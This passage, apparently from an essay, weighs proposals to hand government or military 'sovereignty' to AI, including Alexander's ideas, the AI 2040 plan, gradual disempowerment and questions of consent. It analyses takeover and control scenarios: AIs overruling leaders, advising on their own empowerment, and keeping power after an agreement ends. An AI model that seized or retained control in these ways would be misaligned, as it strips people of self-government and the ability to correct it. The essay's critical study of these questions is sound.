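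Developers could instead try to make only one of the AI's values permanent, a commitment to giving up power whenever people tell it to. If that worked, whoever had the authority to give the AI orders would be in control rather than the AI, and they might dominate everyone else.

### The case for handing over

Scott Alexander started from that danger when he defended handover in October 2026. He argues that a president who wants to become a tyrant usually fails because he needs workers to run the economy and soldiers to run the army, and most of them believe in democracy. Once AI can do both jobs, a few people at the top could seize power and keep it. Requiring several officials to approve each order to the robot army wouldn't help much, since the officials could share the gains. So his most modest proposal is an army of AI soldiers loyal to democracy, which he calls "Kemalist AI".

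The name presumably refers to the Turkish army, which regarded itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. Its history also shows how such a guardian can go wrong. The army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and the prime minister deposed in 1960 was hanged the following year. Soldiers who are loyal to democracy have to decide what democracy requires, and elected politicians may disagree. King Juan Carlos of Spain was a better guardian. When officers stormed parliament in February 1981, he ordered the army to stay loyal to the constitution, the coup collapsed, and elected governments continued to run the country.

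Alexander thinks people recoil from AI government because they see the state as an expression of a nation's life and so believe one of their own should lead it. He prefers to see it as a service provider that supplies public order, coordination and redistribution so that individuals can pursue their own goals. If robots collect rubbish more safely and cleanly than people do, cities will use robots, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. This is persuasive as long as people can dismiss the provider, as a city can if it dislikes its rubbish robots.

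By that standard, his stronger proposals differ a great deal. An AI president would face re-election, so voters could still remove it, provided that whoever commanded the army respected the result. Under the "Parliament of Angels", each citizen would train an AI on their political views, and it would vote as they would if they were wiser and had thousands of hours to read and negotiate. Citizens could override it on any issue. This might be more democratic than most countries are now, although people would have to notice when their AI had drifted from their views. If you opposed a new airport, for example, your AI might vote for it because it calculated, perhaps correctly, that you would change your mind after a year of study that you haven't done.

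In the strongest of the five, "God", people give up these controls. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. His argument from service providers no longer applies, because nobody could fire this AI. He is left with the claim that it would choose well, which Sparrow could accept while still objecting.

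### The plan in *AI 2040*

Teslo calls *AI 2040*, a plan the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the most concrete account of a handover. The group also produced *AI 2027*, and the new plan's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt. They offer it as a recommendation, not a forecast. They expect companies to build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. If the race to build it continues, they fear that people will lose control, or that a tiny group will command the world's only army of superintelligences. In their scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, companies make all their AI research public, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it.

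Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the handover in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the mid-2030s the two countries hold AI at about the level of the best human experts, keep it in guarded data centres, and set it to work on alignment. Once they are very sure this work has succeeded, perhaps around 2040, they give AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government while people keep the "policy layer". Presidents and party leaders would still make everyday decisions. But an AI would control the nuclear missiles, and it would refuse if a leader attempted a coup or tried to launch missiles for no reason.

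This division of labour might prevent a nuclear war, but somebody has to decide which orders count as policy and which as a coup. The German jurist Carl Schmitt wrote in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, meaning the emergency in which the ordinary rules no longer apply. Under the plan, an AI would make that decision, so human governments would keep their powers only as long as it agreed that they were using them properly. That is domination in Pettit's sense, even though the AI would rarely interfere.

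Under *AI 2040 Plan A*, people would delegate more to AIs after the handover. For example, AIs would help decide how humanity spreads into space. In a discussion of the plan, one of its authors wrote that AIs might by then be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the remaining problems, and that people should mostly leave these to them. The author regretted not thinking more carefully about how hard it would be to make AIs that good at philosophy.

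In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the plan deserves serious work but doesn't endorse it. He notes that it requires people to get alignment right on the first try, and that he and the plan's authors would prefer a slower handoff than the one in the story. Alexander says the AIs could wait until 2100 to build a superintelligence if they needed to. But this wait would come after the handoff, so the AIs would decide how long it lasted.

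### Is there a better plan?

In her November 2026 essay, Teslo objects that handover leaves out the people it is supposed to serve. She can't see where most of humanity gets to consent, or what democracy would mean afterwards. She also doubts that anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent. Her objection is strongest against Alexander's "God" and weaker against *AI 2040*, which keeps elected governments. According to Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him, Kokotajlo also wants democratic processes to decide what values superintelligent AIs should have, because a handful of such AIs would otherwise control everything from the robot armies to the information people see.

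Anthropic's Dario Amodei also says that turning government over to AI is a terrible idea. He points out that defenders of autocracy have claimed for more than two thousand years that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. He doubts the claim, but thinks it would be no excuse even if it were true, because legitimacy and self-determination matter more than efficiency. He believes the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. This is a good argument against wanting an AI ruler merely because it would be competent. It is less clear that the argument rules out an elected AI president who could be voted out, since that president's legitimacy would come from voters.

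Amodei distinguishes an AI that runs the world from one that drives a car or designs a cancer drug, and he favours limits on AIs that build their own successors. But a long series of small delegations could lead from the limited kind of AI to the kind that runs the world. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, suggests that people could stay in charge by using trustworthy AIs to monitor the rest and keep the dangerous ones too weak to do much harm. He accepts that this won't work on the present course, because AI is improving too quickly.

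In December 2026 Mowshowitz replied to both men that the AI companies have no real plan. He argues that they know people don't want handover, so they talk about democracy and hope that they and their AIs will work something out in time. He says every alternative he has seen either leads to something worse or would soon collapse. The only plan he knows of that avoids handover and is less likely to fail is not to build superintelligence. Sparrow reached much the same conclusion from the value of freedom alone, while Mowshowitz reaches it by asking which plans would work.

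The main reply is that a ban would fail too. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander notes that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous AI that needs a city-sized data centre today might eventually need only a university's computers. But other agreements have done better. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and nine countries have them today. One commenter on *AI 2040* suggests that a ban should also cover research into better chips, to give the world more time to react if somebody broke it.

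The plan in *AI 2040* isn't clearly more stable than a ban. Someone writing on behalf of the plan's team commented on Mowshowitz's post that the deal had about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening before 2040. People who can keep a complicated agreement going for eleven years might manage a simpler one for longer, and if the complicated one fails, they may never reach the careful handover at the end of it.

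### Losing control without deciding to

People might also lose control without an AI seizing it or anyone deciding to give it up. Jan Kulveit, who wrote *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, and five colleagues described this in the paper "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and stories spread only if people like them. Votes and laws help too, but they work better when institutions need the people who rely on them.

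AI could remove that dependence one sensible step at a time. Firms replace their accountants because AI is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. The government then collects less tax from wages and more from AI companies, so it listens to those companies more. The companies use their money to influence laws and their products to influence what people read. Anyone who refuses to use AI falls behind competitors who do. If organisations handed over a tenth of their remaining human decisions to AI each year, after twenty years people would make only about 12% of the decisions they make now, even though no single year's change would have looked like a loss of control.

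Oil states are a partial precedent. A government funded by oil revenue doesn't need its citizens' taxes, and political scientists have found that such governments tend to be less democratic. Their citizens can still be very comfortable. But Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive at least some loss of citizens' leverage.

*Liberty by design up to speed version* makes a similar argument about armies, companies and governments, all of which fail today if enough people walk out. If machines did the work, the leaders could ignore anyone who left. A few humans would then gain the control that the rest lost. Kulveit and colleagues think even the leaders could lose control, because competition would force them to follow their AIs' advice. That depends on how strong the competition is, since a government with no serious rivals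 could overrule its AIs without falling behind.

*AI 2040* has the same problem. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese summary of the plan, says that AI does about 85% of all work by 2035 in the scenario. By then, Americans live largely on a "citizen's dividend", which Alexander says reaches $1.6 million a year each. So when the sovereignty layer is handed over in 2040, most people would have been without jobs for about five years, and although they could still vote against the handover, they couldn't strike to stop it.

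*Machine god metaphors eat your brain* argues that people who debate whether a "machine god" would be good or evil discard the information they most need. Gradual disempowerment partly supports this, since it could happen with AIs that were nothing like gods. It also makes blame harder to assign. The firm that replaced its accountants didn't wrong humanity, any more than one driver causes a traffic jam. But a government that saw where all these choices were leading and did nothing would have wronged its citizens, because one of a government's main jobs is to prevent harms that nobody can prevent alone.

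### What would count as agreeing to it?

A patient under general anaesthetic gives up all control of her body to surgeons, and they don't wrong her. She knows what they are going to do, could have refused, expects to wake up, and has decided only for herself. Each of these conditions would be hard to meet in a handover of control to AI.

People would need to know what they were agreeing to, and the best-informed adviser would be an AI. *AI 2040* relies on the hope that trustworthy AI forecasters will help voters and politicians see which policies would go well. For most policies that would be a great improvement. But if the decision were whether to give AIs the final say over force, the AIs would be advising on whether to empower themselves or their successors. Voters could ask AIs from rival companies and countries, but all of those might prefer a world in which AIs held power. At a minimum,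 people would need a way to test the advice without having to trust any of these AIs.

Refusing would also have to be a real option. The AI builder whom Teslo quotes accepted permanent rule by AI because he feared extinction more. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint prefers losing it to being shot, but hasn't given it away. If companies first build something that nobody can control and then ask the public whether a friendly AI should take charge of it, a vote in favour would mean very little. For the vote to mean more, governments would have to hold it while it was still possible not to build superintelligence.

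People who voted no would be in a harder position than a patient who refuses surgery, because they would have to live in the same world as everyone else. They could have their own territory, free of AI interference, but like the Sentinelese, they would then depend on a much greater power to leave them alone. Such a territory might be the best anyone could offer them, and it would be far better than nothing.

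A promise that people could take back control would not be enough. Even if the agreement expired after ten years unless people renewed it, an AI that controlled the army could keep ruling anyway. People would need to keep some control of things the AI relied on, such as its electricity supply, and they would need to remember how to run a country without it. Skills disappear when nobody uses them. The US Naval Academy had dropped lessons in navigating by the stars, but brought them back in 2015 because officers worried that an enemy might disable satellite navigation. The Academy could still find people who knew how to do it, but after sixty years of AI government, there might be nobody left who had ever drafted a budget.

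John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person may not give up freedom for good, even if they really want to. He thought we should respect a man's choices because they are an exercise of his freedom, and a man who sells himself into slavery uses one choice to end all the others. Even those who think a person may give up their own freedom should hesitate over humanity handing over control permanently, because it would also bind people who weren't there to agree.

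On present population trends, most of the people alive about sixteen years after a worldwide vote to hand over control would have been under eighteen at the time or not yet born. Thomas Jefferson had the same worry about constitutions in 1789, when he used mortality tables to work out how long it takes for most of a generation of adults to die, and concluded that every constitution ought to expire after nineteen years. Few countries have followed his advice, but nearly all of them let later generations amend the constitution they inherit. A permanent handover would take that power away. An obedient AI could also take it away by enforcing one generation's wishes on the next. In the discussion of the *AI 2040* scenario, one commenter fears that religious communities would instruct their AIs to keep them, and presumably their children, faithful for ever. Another suggests a universal rule against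 making permanent commitments without some understanding of what is being given up. The scenario bans slavery and torture but, as noted in that discussion, doesn't specify whether people born into a community would have a right to leave it.

### What people say they want

No pollster has asked people for anything like consent on these terms, but some have asked about parts of the question. In a 2019 survey by IE University in Madrid, a quarter of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021 the university asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to their data. In Europe 51% supported the idea, with higher support in Spain (66%), Italy (59%) and Estonia (56%), but in Britain 69% opposed it. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents supported it and 60% of Americans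 opposed it.

People respond much less favorably to questions about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building it without safeguards, also asked 2,000 American adults about it in its 2025 survey. Of these, 64% thought developers shouldn't build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

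These results can easily be consistent. Someone fed up with politicians might like to give a neutral machine a few seats, which a later parliament could take back, and still not want anyone to build an AI that could never be removed. Support for AI legislators in 2021 may have been mostly a complaint about human ones, since few respondents could have had a clear idea of what such an AI would be like. A better survey would ask people whether they would vote for a competent, kind and explicitly permanent AI government, and then ask them about the same government limited to ten years.

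### Is a comfortable zoo an existential catastrophe?

In 2013, Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can happen without anyone dying. He includes cases where civilisation survives but can never escape a bad state, and he notes that the inhabitants might want to stay in it.

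Even if people live comfortably, whether they are wronged depends on how much they lose. Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. Suppose an AI keeps a billion people happy on Earth for the billion years or so that the planet might stay habitable. That comes to 10¹⁸ years of life, or one part in 10¹⁶ of the total. If only human lives count, confining people to Earth permanently would destroy almost all of humanity's potential, while confining them for a thousand years would destroy very little.

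But both definitions can count the AI as well. Bostrom's covers any intelligent life that began on Earth, and Ord says his should include any new kinds of moral agents that humanity gives rise to. If the AI filled the galaxies with conscious beings who lived wonderful lives, it would fulfill that potential in humanity's place, and the human zoo might not be an existential catastrophe. If the AI were unconscious, the same zoo would be one of the worst things that could happen, and the people inside might not be able to tell which was the case.

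Kulveit and colleagues instead call the permanent disempowerment of humanity an existential catastrophe in itself. Their usage fits the ordinary meaning of "humanity" better than Ord's does. It also avoids the awkward result that people could lose all say in their future without this counting as a loss.

Someone who sees no reason to create extra happy people, now or in a billion years, won't be much troubled by the missing 10³⁴ years, but they can still object to the zoo on Sparrow's grounds. They could object to Bernard Williams's well-meaning aliens for the same reason if the aliens governed humans instead of removing them. A catastrophe also doesn't have to wrong anyone. If everyone on Earth, fully informed and free to refuse, decided to have no children and to spend their last years in an AI's care, humanity's potential would be gone, but it would be hard to find anyone with a complaint.
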